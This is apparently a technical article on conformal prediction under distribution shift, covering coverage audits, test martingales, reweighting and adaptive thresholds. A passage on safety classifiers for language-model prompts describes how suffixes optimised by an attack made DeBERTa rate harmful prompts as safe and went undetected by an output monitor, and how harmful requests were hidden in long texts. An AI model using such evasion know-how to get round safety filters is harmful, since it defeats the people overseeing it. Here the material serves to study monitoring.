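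The figure of 25 also depends on a bound that is tighter when losses vary little between patients. The bound works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each scan that the average loss is below 10%. The money grows when a scan's loss is below 10% and shrinks when it is above. If the true average were 10% or more, the gambler would have at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten units, so reaching ten units justifies the threshold with 90% confidence.

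The more common Hoeffding–Bentkus bound needed 30–40 scans for the same organs. With 25 scans, it gave thresholds so low that, for five of the six organs, at most 1% of the outlined voxels belonged to the organ.

Conformal risk control, which limits only the average loss over holdouts, needed 10–15 scans. With 25 scans, it kept the mean loss below 10%, but in the worst organ 17.4% of individual scans had a loss above 10%. With the betting bound, at most 1% did. Adhikary and colleagues note that all these counts are somewhat optimistic because the local holdout and the test scans came from the same site.

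Salem and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B from a harder exam to the science questions. At a 10% error limit and 95% confidence, certification requires at least 29 answered questions with no errors, so 25 examples are too few even for a perfect model. The threshold from the harder exam was safe but stricter than necessary, and the model answered only 29% of the science questions. Adding 500 science questions to the old holdout raised this to 42%, while using the 500 science questions alone raised it to 70%.

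At a 90% target, the 1,000 image classes need at least nine examples each, or 9,000 in total. With 15 examples per class, the 53% coverage in the worst class is probably mostly due to bad luck rather than a failure of recalibration. The threshold for a class with 15 examples is its largest score, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of covering less than 63% of future cases. About one of the 1,000 classes will be that unlucky, and measuring its coverage on a few dozen images adds more noise.

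With more labelled drawings, Sharma and Dutta reached 75% coverage in the worst class. Even if every class had exactly 90% coverage, the lowest of 1,000 measurements on 50 images each would be about 74%.

### What a synthetic holdout could have anticipated

The causes of these failures differ in how much a developer can know before deployment.

A changed prompt or model is the easiest case, because the developer has the new template or model before its release and can run the old holdout questions through it. The questions and correct answers remain real, and only the scores are new. If the model answers in free text, people have to judge its new answers.

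An altered holdout can reproduce the population differences that the developer knows about. In the kidney study, deleting the same seven measurements from the Vellore holdout would have shown, before any Boston patient was involved, how much coverage depends on them. A holdout with more hard questions would have exposed the weakness of the single threshold in Salem and colleagues' test.

Simulating the expected differences can miss unknown ones. Someone preparing the organ thresholds for cancer patients would probably have simulated surgery, the obvious difference. Even realistic simulations of surgery would have missed most of the problem, because the thresholds failed about as badly in patients without organ removal.

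A holdout can be made deliberately hard instead of realistic. Sharma and Dutta found that thresholds set on drawings gave about 93% coverage on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 91–92% on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs. Thresholds set on ImageNet-V2 gave only 88% coverage on drawings. The harder holdout maintained average coverage but did not fix the low coverage of the worst classes.

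A language model could rewrite curated test items to look more like real users' prompts, with typing errors, missing context and odd requests, but how realistic they were would depend on how well the developer already understands the users. Once the system is running, a sample of its own harmless traffic is a better source. Before launch, prompts from another service's users may be the best substitute, since Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds transferred more reliably between their two collections of user prompts than from the Dolly dataset to either.

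Generated attacks can make a holdout set more varied and reveal weaknesses in a detector. But they can't support a guarantee about future attacks, because attackers may search for prompts that pass the deployed threshold, and finding one changes the distribution of attacks again. The false-alarm rate is easier to guarantee, since ordinary users have no reason to search for prompts that the detector will block.

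## Checking whether coverage holds in use

A check on a deployed system can test for a change in the inputs, a change in the scores, or a fall in coverage. The guarantee concerns only coverage, and checking coverage requires labelled cases or an assumption that replaces them. Many monitoring tools track inputs or model outputs instead, because these are available immediately and take almost no effort to record.

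*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of how changed inputs and wrong predictions can occur separately in a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, the inputs change, but coverage doesn't suffer because their outcomes are easy to predict. If a new microbe makes sepsis more severe in children, the patients' records can look the same as before while the predictions become wrong.

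Scores can also be misleading. The conformal score of the true answer can't be computed until the label arrives. Without labels, a tool can instead record the model's confidence in its own answers, but this can stay the same while the answers get worse. Even a real change in the conformal scores affects coverage only if it changes the share of scores at or below the threshold.

### Measuring the coverage of a fixed threshold

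The simplest audit is to fix the threshold and then measure its coverage on labelled cases that weren't used to set it. Zwart (2026) explains in *Conformal Tradeoffs* that the separation matters because, with a fixed threshold, each random case is an independent hit or miss with the same probability. The number of misses therefore follows a binomial distribution, which gives an exact confidence interval for coverage. If 30 of 250 audited cases are misses, for example, measured coverage is 88%, with a 95% interval from about 83% to 92%.

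Measuring coverage on the holdout gives no information about coverage in deployment, because the procedure picks the threshold so that a fixed share of the holdout scores fall at or below it, whatever the deployed cases look like.

For a yes-or-no classifier, Zwart's audit also sorts the cases into a table with eight cells, one for each combination of output ("yes", "no", both or neither) and true label. The table gives the coverage, as well as the share of cases without a definite answer and the share with a definite but wrong answer. Two thresholds with equal coverage can differ in the other two shares. The exact intervals hold only if the user chose the quantities and the threshold before the audit. A user who tries many thresholds on the audit cases and keeps the best one is using those cases as a second holdout.

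The next table shows how many random labelled cases an audit needs to detect a shortfall. It uses the normal approximation, a 5% chance of a false alarm when coverage is on target, and an 80% chance of detecting the lower coverage.

| Target coverage | Actual coverage | Labelled cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | about 70 |
| 90% | 85% | about 250 |
| 90% | 88% | about 1,470 |
| 99% | 98% | about 790 |

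An exact test needs slightly more cases. With 250 cases and a 90% coverage target, the alarm has to be set at 34 misses to keep the false alarm rate below 5%, and it then detects 85% coverage about 76% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 270 cases.

Showing that failures are rare is harder than looking for a shortfall. To claim a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, an auditor needs 299 random cases without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 cases. For a limit of 0.1%, the minimum is 2,995 cases without a failure. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5% meets the 1% limit, but it will fail the 299-case audit 78% of the time.

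### Checking a synthetic holdout before release

A developer who calibrated on synthetic data can use a small labelled sample of real cases either to compare the whole distribution of real scores with the synthetic one or to measure coverage at the threshold. Comparing the distributions can reveal what is wrong with the generator, but it may flag differences that don't affect coverage, and it can miss a small difference in the upper tail.

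In an earlier example, the generator never produces the hardest 5% of cases, so coverage is 85.5% instead of 90%. The synthetic and real score curves differ by at most 5 percentage points. The standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the curves, and a gap of that size becomes significant only with about 740 real cases. Counting misses at the threshold detects the shortfall 80% of the time with about 310 real cases.

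A developer who has 250 random labelled cases from deployment may not need the synthetic holdout, because they can calibrate on those cases directly. At a 90% target, this gives the right coverage on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. An audit of that size makes more sense when the threshold is already in use or when real cases become available only after release. If measured coverage falls short, the developer can use the same cases to set a new threshold, but then needs fresh cases to audit it.

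### Labelling only the doubtful cases

People often label the cases that the system has flagged, since someone looks at those anyway. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a month and flags 1,000 as doubtful. It misses the true answer in 30% of the flagged cases and 6% of the others, which makes 840 misses, or 8.4% of all cases. Reviewers who label only the flagged cases will measure an error rate of 30%.

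The bias can also go in the other direction. If the operators of a safety filter review only the prompts it blocked, they will find its false alarms but none of the attacks it let through.

Reviewers can still label a larger share of the doubtful cases if they know the probability with which they selected each case. They then weight each labelled case by one divided by that probability. Suppose they draw 200 of the 1,000 doubtful cases and 300 of the other 9,000, and find about 60 misses among the doubtful cases and 18 among the others. The raw error rate is 78 out of 500, or 15.6%. With weights of 5 and 30, the estimate is 60 × 5 + 18 × 30 = 840 misses, or 8.4% of the 10,000 cases, which is correct.

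This works only if every case has some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for a group that nobody labels. The simple binomial interval also no longer applies. Labelling doubtful cases at a higher rate doesn't necessarily make the estimate more precise. In the example, its standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, slightly larger than with 500 cases drawn at random, because most of the misses are among the cases that looked fine.

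### Coverage among the positive cases

An audit of average coverage can still overlook the cases that matter most. Let π be the share of positive cases, such as patients with a disease, and C the coverage among them. Misses among the positives make up π(1−C) of all cases. Since all misses together make up at most α,

π(1−C) ≤ α, and therefore C ≥ 1 − α/π.

When 22.8% of cases are positive, 90% average coverage guarantees only 56.1% coverage of the positives. Guaranteeing 90% coverage of the positives from the average alone would require a nominal coverage of 97.7%. If positives make up 10% of cases or less, 90% average coverage guarantees no coverage of them.

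Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, found coverage close to this floor in a study of lung cancer patients. The positive cases were patients who died within two years. The system sends a patient home without review if the prediction set contains only "survives", and a person reviews all other patients. Li and colleagues trained the models on one group of patients and audited them on another group, which had 123 patients and 28 deaths.

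The death rate was lower in the new group, so Li and colleagues first adjust the predicted risks. They add the same constant to every risk on the log-odds scale, chosen so that the average predicted risk matches the observed death rate. They split the 123 patients into 31 for this adjustment, 31 for setting the threshold and 61 for the audit. These sets don't overlap, so the rule is audited only on labels that weren't used to create it. The table shows averages over 200 random splits at a 90% target.

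| Model and rule | Patients sent to review | Share of the deaths that the system had released |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical data, one threshold, no adjustment | 100% | 0% |
| Clinical data, one threshold, adjusted | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Clinical data, a threshold per class | 95.6% | 1.7% |
| Scan features, one threshold, no adjustment | 47.8% | 41.1% |
| Scan features, one threshold, adjusted | 47.8% | 41.0% |
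| Scan features, a threshold per class | 98.0% | 1.9% |

For the clinical model, the adjustment more than halved the number of reviews and only slightly reduced average coverage, from 91.7% to 91.0%. But coverage among the patients who died fell from 100% to 61%, so those first two results alone would be misleading. The misses among patients who died amounted to 8.9% of all patients, nearly all of the system's 9% error rate. Of the patients the system released, 14.8% died within two years, compared with 22.8% of the whole group.

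Setting a separate threshold for each class maintained coverage for the patients who died, but mainly by sending nearly everyone to review. With a 90% coverage target, a finite threshold for the positive class requires at least nine positive cases, and a random sample of 31 patients includes only about seven. Li and colleagues calculate that a developer needs at least 55 patients to keep the chance of getting fewer than nine positive cases below 10%.

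They attribute the high review rate to this shortage of positives, but that can't be the whole explanation. When they used 61 patients to set the thresholds, the chance of having too few fell to 1%, yet 85% of patients still went to review. The model probably doesn't separate the two groups well enough to release many patients safely.

The audit also has too few positives. A set of 61 patients contains about 14 deaths, and if the system covers 9 of them, the 95% interval for coverage runs from roughly 35% to 87%. Repeating the split 200 times doesn't add patients. Detecting that coverage among positives is 85% instead of 90% would take about 250 deaths, or about 1,100 patients at this death rate. The study also left out patients whose two-year outcome was unknown, so its figures illustrate how the failure occurs but are not reliable estimates for other hospitals.

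### Betting on a change

Repeating an audit creates another problem. If each monthly audit has a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one false alarm will occur within ten months 40% of the time. Conformal test martingales limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. Like the betting bound that Adhikary and colleagues used for organ outlines, they keep track of a gambler's money, but here the gambler bets on p-values:

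1. Start with one unit of money.
2. Before each new case, choose a bet ε of −1, 0 or 1, using only the earlier p-values.
3. When the case's label arrives, compute its score and then its p-value p, the share of all scores so far that are at least as high. Break ties at random.
4. Multiply the money by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), and add the case to the comparison set.
5. Raise an alarm if the money reaches 1/δ.

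If the cases are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The average multiplier is then exactly 1, whatever the bet, so the gambler can't expect to make money. The probability that the money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, by Ville's inequality, a standard result about fair games. Setting the alarm at 100 units therefore limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

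Suppose that after a change every new score is in the upper half of the earlier ones, so p is always below 0.5. A gambler who keeps betting on low p-values (ε = −1) multiplies the money by 1.5 − p each time. The money grows by about 24% per case and reaches 100 units after about 21 cases. The tests in *WATCH* spread the money over all three bets and move it between them, because nobody knows in advance which way the scores will shift.

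An alarm means that the cases are probably not exchangeable, but coverage may not have fallen. In an experiment with data from the US medical spending survey, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of respondents after the 500th of 3,000 test cases. The standard martingale raised an alarm even though coverage of the ordinary prediction sets rose above the 90% target.

Their weighted version avoids such alarms by weighting each earlier score in the p-value according to how typical its input is of the new cases. A second martingale, computed only from the inputs, determines when this reweighting begins. In the spending data, the weighted martingale raised no alarm, coverage stayed on target, and the prediction intervals became narrower.

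After reweighting begins, an alarm means either that the relationship between inputs and answers has changed or that the estimated weights are wrong. The input martingale helps to distinguish the two: if only the weighted martingale has risen, the relationship has probably changed, and if both have risen, the inputs have probably shifted too far for reweighting to correct. In a test on small photographs with altered brightness, the weighted martingale raised no alarm for slight or moderate changes but did for the strongest.

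The false-alarm limit for the weighted version relies on the assumption that a new case may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. Earlier versions of the paper left out this assumption. Prinster and colleagues corrected the theorem after finding a counterexample with three observations. The assumption holds for the kind of shift in their experiments. However, to save computing time, the software stops adding cases to the comparison set once reweighting begins. The later p-values then share the same comparison examples, so they lack the strict independence that the theorem requires.

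### Testing for a higher error rate

*Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) tests the guarantee more directly, by checking whether the error rate in deployment exceeds the original rate by more than a chosen tolerance. The test needs extra labelled cases from before deployment to estimate the original rate. It limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a change that leaves the error rate the same or lowers it should not trigger an alarm.

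Prinster and colleagues compared the two approaches after harmful changes in the relationship between inputs and answers. Both approaches allowed at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the tolerance was zero. For ordinary prediction sets, the table shows the number of labelled cases between the change and the alarm, averaged over 200 runs.

| Data | Test martingale | Podkopaev and Ramdas's test |
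|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 115 | 475 |
| Bike rentals | 192 | 608 |
| Superconductors | 170 | 813 |

Weighted prediction sets gave similar delays. The martingale is three to five times faster partly because it uses the exact rank of each score, whereas the other test uses only whether the prediction set missed the answer. But its speed also comes from testing for a broader range of changes. A martingale that bets in both directions will also react if the answers become easier to predict, so an alarm should lead to an audit of coverage before anyone changes the threshold.

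A user who can accept occasional false alarms can get faster detection. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the gains from bets started at every earlier time, so losses during a long quiet period matter less. It guarantees a minimum average time until the first false alarm, rather than limiting the chance of ever raising one. In the comparison, this minimum was 20,000 cases. With weighted sets, the detection delay for medical spending was then 102 cases, compared with 111 for a matching version of Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. The delays were 156 and 154 cases for bike rentals, and 143 and 193 for superconductors. There was no real difference for bike rentals, although the paper describes the martingales as significantly faster here too.

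These delays are all measured in labelled cases. In the lung cancer study, each label took two years to arrive, so even a test that needs only 20 cases would detect a change at least two years late. The tests also track a single average over all cases, so a test of the overall error rate can miss a fall in coverage in one group if coverage rises in another. To catch this, the user would need to run a separate test for each group and divide the false-alarm limit among them.

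### Alarms without labels

Operators of safety classifiers, which judge whether a prompt to a language model is harmful, rarely get labels in time. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a monitor that uses only the classifier's output, the estimated probability that a prompt is unsafe. It compares the latest 100 or 200 outputs with the same number from the start of the stream, and raises an alarm when the largest gap between the two distributions exceeds a limit. Leong set this limit using 50 streams without a change.

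The main test had 800 runs, covering four classifiers and five kinds of change. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 from a different source, such as known attacks or reworded harmful requests. Leong counted a detection if the monitor raised its first alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without the change. The monitor detected 86.8% of the changes by this standard, and its average delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 prompts.

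The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 runs, so the other 13.2% were false alarms, not missed changes. It also raised an alarm in 2% to 9.5% of the unchanged streams, depending on the classifier. The true rates may be higher, because the prompts in those streams also helped to set the limit. Each stream had only 500 prompts. A service that receives 50,000 prompts a day handles 100 times as many, so even a 2% rate would mean about two false alarms a day.

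When Leong mixed harmless prompts from several sources, including creative writing and computer code, one classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

Leong stresses that the test measures a constructed change in the classifier's outputs, not a loss of accuracy. The prompts went from harmless to mostly harmful, so even a classifier that recognised every harmful prompt would have set off the alarm. The monitor also detected a change that hid harmful requests inside long texts, although the software cut every text to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 prompts.

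In a separate test, the monitor failed in the opposite way, by missing harmful prompts. Leong took 22 harmful prompts with suffixes that an attack had optimised until the classifier DeBERTa rated them as safe. In four of them, the software had cut off the suffix, so they were no longer successful attacks. The monitor on DeBERTa's outputs raised no alarm in 38 of 40 runs, because successful attacks, the failures that matter most to a safety filter, produce the same low outputs as harmless traffic.

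The monitor can also miss harmful prompts when they are a small share of traffic. In simulations, it caught them at least 80% of the time only once they made up about 20% of traffic. CUSUM, a method that accumulates small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate at 4%, after about 930 prompts. On the mixed harmless traffic, however, one run of CUSUM raised false alarms in every stream and another in only 6.6% of streams, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

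### When the repair fails silently

After an alarm, Leong's system tries to restore coverage without labels by giving more weight to holdout examples that resemble the new prompts. It estimates the weights by training a simple classifier to tell old prompts from new ones, using the numbers that the safety classifier computes internally for each prompt. Each prompt has between 768 and 4,096 of these numbers, and there are only a few hundred prompts.

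For three of the four safety classifiers, the old and new prompts were perfectly separable, so every holdout example looked unlike the new prompts and received the lowest permitted weight. Because equal weights cancel out, the reweighting had almost no effect. With Llama Guard, a classifier built on a language model, coverage of known attacks was about 56% after reweighting, against a target of 90%.

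The usual diagnostic, effective sample size, didn't reveal the problem. It measures how many equally weighted examples the holdout is worth, and a low value means a few examples dominate. Here all the weights were the same, so the effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which looks ideal.

Leong found a better check by applying the method to two random samples of unchanged prompts. For one of the affected classifiers, the separating model told the samples apart with 94% accuracy on the prompts it had learned from but did no better than chance on others, so it had memorised the prompts. Reducing the internal numbers to 32 per prompt raised coverage of known attacks by 33 points for Llama Guard and by 20.5 points for ShieldGemma, another classifier of the same type. With 128 numbers, coverage collapsed again for both.

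These gains are little evidence of whether reweighting would work in practice. Leong's holdout contained only harmless prompts, and all the prompts after the change had the label "harmful". Reweighting by inputs assumes that inputs and labels stay related in the same way and that the holdout contains examples like the new ones, but a holdout with only one label gives no evidence about the other.

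### Estimating the errors instead of observing them

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou and colleagues (2024) try to detect increases in error directly. They keep Podkopaev and Ramdas's approach but replace the unknown errors with predictions from a second model, trained to estimate when the first is wrong. The method can raise an alarm when more cases come from a region where the first model is known to be weak, without raising one for harmless changes in the inputs.

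Without labels, this check assumes that the second model still detects errors after the change. If the same inputs now have different answers, as with the new microbe in the sepsis example, the second model's estimates stay the same and the check raises no alarm. Labelling a small random sample of cases can test this assumption and also estimates the true error rate.

### Refusing unusual questions

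Another approach checks each question separately and declines those that look unlike the holdout. *SConU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models. It measures the model's uncertainty about a question by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. It then uses a conformal p-value to compare this entropy with that of the holdout questions. With 99 holdout questions and a cut-off of 5%, the system declines a question if at most four of them had entropy at least as high.

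In one experiment, Wang and colleagues calibrated the model LLaMA-3.1-8B on psychology questions and tested it on 13 other subjects. The limit on the error rate was 28%, but the actual rate was usually higher and reached 83% for mathematics. After filtering, the rate fell to 15% for mathematics and was within the limit for the other subjects. A stricter version, which counts a holdout question only if the model's prediction set for it contains the right answer, also kept the error rate within the limit when they calibrated on other subjects.

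The lower error rate applies only to the questions that the system still answers. With the stricter version and a holdout from psychology or biology, every remaining question had a single-answer prediction set, and in most subjects all of these answers were correct. The filter had evidently kept the easy questions, so its usefulness depends on how many questions it removes.

Wang and colleagues split each subject's questions at random, which makes the two halves exchangeable by construction. Yet they also see signs of broken exchangeability within single subjects, such as an average error rate of 10.19% at a limit of 10%. The error rate had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across splits, so such a small excess is no evidence of a problem.

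The filter's main weakness is that it measures the model's uncertainty, not its errors. A question the model answers confidently but wrongly has low entropy and a high p-value, so it passes. A single p-value above the cut-off also doesn't show that the question comes from the same distribution as the holdout. If a new group of users asks about a topic on which the model has learned outdated facts, every question can pass the filter while coverage falls. Detecting this drop would require correct answers from outside the model.

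## Correcting the threshold for a shift

If coverage has fallen in deployment, recalibrating on fresh labelled cases is the most reliable fix. A developer who can't get enough of them can reweight the old holdout to resemble deployment, choose a stricter threshold that leaves room for a limited shift, or adjust the threshold after each observed error. Each of these alternatives replaces exchangeability with another assumption and can fail when that assumption is false.

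### Reweighting the holdout

Suppose a holdout has 800 easy cases and 200 hard ones, while half the cases in deployment are hard. The table shows how often the system misses the true answer at the current threshold.

| | Share of holdout | Share of deployment | Weight | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 80% | 50% | 0.625 | 2% |
| Hard cases | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 30% |

The error rate on the holdout is 7.6%, which looks acceptable for a 90% target, but in deployment it is 16%. Weighted conformal prediction, the method from *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, gives each holdout example a weight equal to its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the holdout. Here the weights are 50/80 and 50/20. The weighted error rate is

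0.8 × 0.625 × 2% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 30% = 16%,

so the procedure raises the threshold until the weighted rate meets the 10% limit.

The exact rule also gives the new case a weight. Write r₁, …, rₙ for the weights of the holdout examples and r for the weight of the new case. As Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, describe it, the threshold is the smallest score s for which

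(total weight of holdout scores at or below s) / (r₁ + … + rₙ + r) ≥ 1 − α.

If all weights are 1, this is the ordinary rule. The proof changes only in the rank argument, which ordinarily treats each of the n+1 examples as equally likely to be the new one. Under the shift, a hard example is four times as likely to be the new one as an easy example, which matches the ratio of their weights, 2.5 to 0.625. Average coverage is therefore still at least 1−α.

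A new hard case needs a larger holdout than a new easy case to get a finite threshold. With 16 easy and 4 hard examples in the holdout, the weights sum to 20. For a new hard case, the left side of the formula can't exceed 20/22.5, or 88.9%, so at a 90% target the system outputs every possible answer. For a new easy case, the maximum is 97%, so the threshold is finite.

Unequal weights also make the estimate noisier. The usual measure of this effect is the effective sample size, (Σrᵢ)²/Σrᵢ², which is 640 for the 1,000 examples here. This figure overstates the precision of the weighted error rate, because most misses are among the 200 hard cases, which have the largest weights. The weighted error rate is only about as precise as one from 450 random deployed cases.

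### What weighting cannot repair

The guarantee requires correct weights and the same relationship between inputs and answers in the holdout as in deployment. The holdout must also contain every kind of case that occurs in deployment, or the system must be able to recognise the kinds that are missing. Generated data can violate all of these conditions.

In an earlier example, a generator never produced the hardest 5% of cases, and coverage was 85.5% instead of 90%. Weighting the generated examples doesn't help. They are all slightly too common by the same factor, so they get equal weights, which cancel out, and the missing cases have no examples to weight up. If the system could recognise a missing case when it arrived, the correct weight r would be infinite and the system would output every possible answer, which is safe. But a developer who could recognise these cases would probably have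 noticed that the generator left them out.

The labels in the holdout can also follow a different rule from those in deployment. Suppose the holdout in the first example came from a generator whose hard images look like real ones but always show their class clearly enough for the label to be certain. The system might then miss 15% of the generated hard cases instead of 30%. Even with weights that are exactly right for the inputs, the weighted error rate would be 8.5%, and the developer would accept a threshold that misses 16% in deployment.

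The developer usually has to estimate the weights, typically by training a classifier to distinguish holdout inputs from deployed ones. With equal numbers of both, an ideal classifier would give a hard case a 71% chance of coming from deployment, and the odds of 71 to 29 give the weight of about 2.5. The weights collapse if the classifier can separate the two sources perfectly using a trace of the generator, such as the watermark in an earlier example. This happened in Leong's tests of safety classifiers.

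### Weights for language-model prompts

Lin and colleagues try to avoid this collapse for prompts. Their method converts each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and trains the classifier on these numbers. When the old and new prompts differ greatly, the new case's weight, r, can be so large that the system outputs every answer. The method therefore also replaces r with the largest weight in the holdout, so all new prompts share one threshold.

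This loses the exact guarantee. Lin and colleagues prove a bound like the one by Barber and colleagues, but computing the distances in it requires labels from deployment.

The experiments used multiple-choice exam questions from 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. Each of 16 language models chose among six answers, with a coverage target of 90%. The standard method's coverage fell well below 90% on some pairs for every model, and on more than half the pairs for several models. The new method raised median coverage for all 16 models, with moderately larger answer sets.

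Larger sets alone would also raise coverage, so Lin and colleagues checked where coverage improved. It rose most for the pairs where the standard method had done worst, and barely changed where that method had already met the target. They take this as strong evidence that the method corrects for the shift, but a stricter threshold for every pair would produce the same pattern. With normally distributed scores, moving from the 90% to the 95% threshold raises coverage from 61% to 74% when deployed scores are one standard deviation higher, but only from 96% to 98% when they are half a standard deviation lower. Comparing the two methods at equal average set size would show how much the weights contribute.

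### Certifying or refusing

Some systems can decline to answer, and their operators often want to guarantee both a low error rate among the answers and a minimum share of cases answered. After a shift, there may be no threshold that satisfies both. Suppose a miss in the easy/hard example is a wrong answer, the limit is 10% errors among answered cases, and the system can recognise only whether a case is easy or hard. Out of 100 deployed cases, it can answer all 50 easy ones and at most 20 of the hard ones, with an expected 1 + 6 = 7 errors in 70 answers. An operator who wants to answer 80% of cases can't stay within the limit. The unweighted holdout doesn't reveal this problem, because its error rate is 7.6% even if the system answers everything.

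Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, propose a rule that certifies both promises or refuses. It uses labelled holdout examples and unlabelled inputs from deployment:

1. Divide the inputs into groups chosen in advance, and estimate one weight per group from its share of each sample.
2. For each threshold on a fixed list, use the weighted holdout to test whether errors among answered cases stay within the limit, with a margin for mistakes in the weights.
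3. Use the unlabelled deployed inputs to test whether the system would answer enough cases.
4. Among the thresholds that pass both tests, choose the one with the highest certified share of answers. If none passes, refuse.

The amount of data needed grows quickly as the required share approaches the maximum, which is 70% in the example. Requiring 65% instead of 60% halves the gap to the maximum, so it takes roughly four times as many labelled and unlabelled cases.

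In an audit of 1,024 simulated settings, the rule certified 583 with the true weights but only 8 with estimated weights. Neither version violated its guarantees. Ordinary weighted conformal prediction, which doesn't offer both guarantees together, violated them by a statistically clear margin in 40 settings, and a rule that treated estimated weights as exact did so in 662. Eight certificates without a failure are weak evidence, so confidence in the version with estimated weights has to come from the proof, which assumes that the weight is constant within each group.

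That assumption can't simply be dropped. Liu and colleagues prove that if a developer knows only an upper limit on the weights, no valid rule can reliably certify all the achievable cases, however much data is available. They also tested the rule on a shift between two sets of real questions, from SQuAD to NewsQA, whose questions are about news articles. The rule certified nothing, and a later analysis suggested that the required share of answers was unachievable.

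### Leaving a margin for the shift

A developer who can't estimate weights can assume that the deployment distribution is within a stated distance of the holdout distribution and calibrate more strictly. A total variation distance of ε adds at most ε to the error rate, so calibrating at α − ε keeps the error rate at or below α. With ε = 0.05, a 90% coverage target needs the threshold for 95%, and the smallest usable holdout grows from 9 examples to 19.

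The next table shows the effect for normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1.

| Increase in mean score after deployment | Total variation distance | Coverage, 90% threshold | Coverage, 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.125 | 0.05 | 87.6% | 93.6% |
| 0.36 | 0.14 | 82.1% | 90.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 78.3% | 87.4% |

In this case the stricter threshold tolerates a distance of 0.14, nearly three times the allowance, because the bound covers the worst possible shift and an even increase in all scores is milder than that. The stricter threshold also makes the answer sets larger, even if no shift occurs.

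The allowance must also be smaller than α. The distance in the easy/hard example is 0.3, so this approach can't give a useful threshold at a 90% target, where α is 0.1. Limiting the weights works better there. If no kind of case is more than B times as common in deployment as in the holdout, the error rate in deployment is at most Bα. With B = 2.5, calibrating for 96% coverage on the holdout guarantees 90% in deployment, and the developer doesn't need to know which cases are hard. But B is infinite if the holdout lacks any kind of deployed case, however rare, whereas a missing 5% adds only 0.05 to the total variation distance.

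A method that protects against every permitted shift can be too cautious to use. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, a baseline that guarded against the worst case certified none of the 1,024 settings.

### Justifying the distance for a simulator

Such allowances are useful when calibration scores come from a simulator. In robotics, a score can measure how far a predicted path is from the true one, and developers can generate as many scores as they want from simulated runs. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of conformal methods for autonomous systems, derives the basic guarantee for exchangeable scores. Applying a threshold from simulated runs to the physical machine therefore needs a separate argument about the distance between the simulated and real distributions.

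Operating records could help bound the distance. Suppose they show that conditions outside the simulator, such as snow or a faulty sensor, occur in at most 5% of runs. If the simulator is exact for all other runs, the distance is at most 0.05, whatever happens in that 5%. It is hard to establish that the simulator is exact under ordinary conditions, because even a small constant error in friction or lighting adds to the distance.

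Errors also accumulate over a run. If each simulated step is within 0.001 of the real one, given the same history, a simulated run of 100 steps can differ from a real run by up to about 0.095. At a 90% target, that is nearly the whole allowed error rate of 0.1. A test that compares single steps can therefore make a simulator look much more accurate than it is over complete runs.

Measuring the distance requires real runs. A finite sample can bound the largest gap between the two score curves, which is enough for coverage, though it can't usefully bound total variation between arbitrary continuous distributions. By a standard inequality, showing with 95% confidence that the gap is at most 0.05 takes about 600 real runs, even if the measured curves match perfectly. A developer with that many real runs could calibrate on them directly.

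Testing only the threshold in question requires fewer physical runs. If the stricter threshold actually covers 95% of physical runs, a test on about 180 runs has an 80% chance of confirming, with 95% confidence, that coverage is at least 90%. This test replaces the assumed distance, and the simulator is then used only to choose which threshold to test.

The spacecraft study by Chenni and colleagues shows that an allowance can meet its coverage target even when the assumption behind it is false. The 95% threshold from rendered images also worked on photographs, so an allowance of 0.05 would have met a 90% target. But coverage collapsed at the 70% target, which means that the score distributions were at least 0.68 apart, far more than the 0.05 that the allowance assumes.

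### Adjusting the threshold after each error

Adaptive conformal inference doesn't require any limit on the shift. It changes the error level that it uses for calibration after each case. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, who credit the method to Gibbs and Candès, give the rule as

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the system missed the answer to case t and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. The next threshold is the one that the past scores, often only the most recent ones, give at error level αₜ₊₁.

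With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.009, which makes the system more cautious, and each success raises it by 0.001. The changes balance when one case in ten is a miss. Starting from 0.1, twelve misses in a row push the level below zero, and the system then outputs every possible answer.

The guarantee follows from adding up the changes. After T cases,

average error − α = (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/(γT), with t = T.

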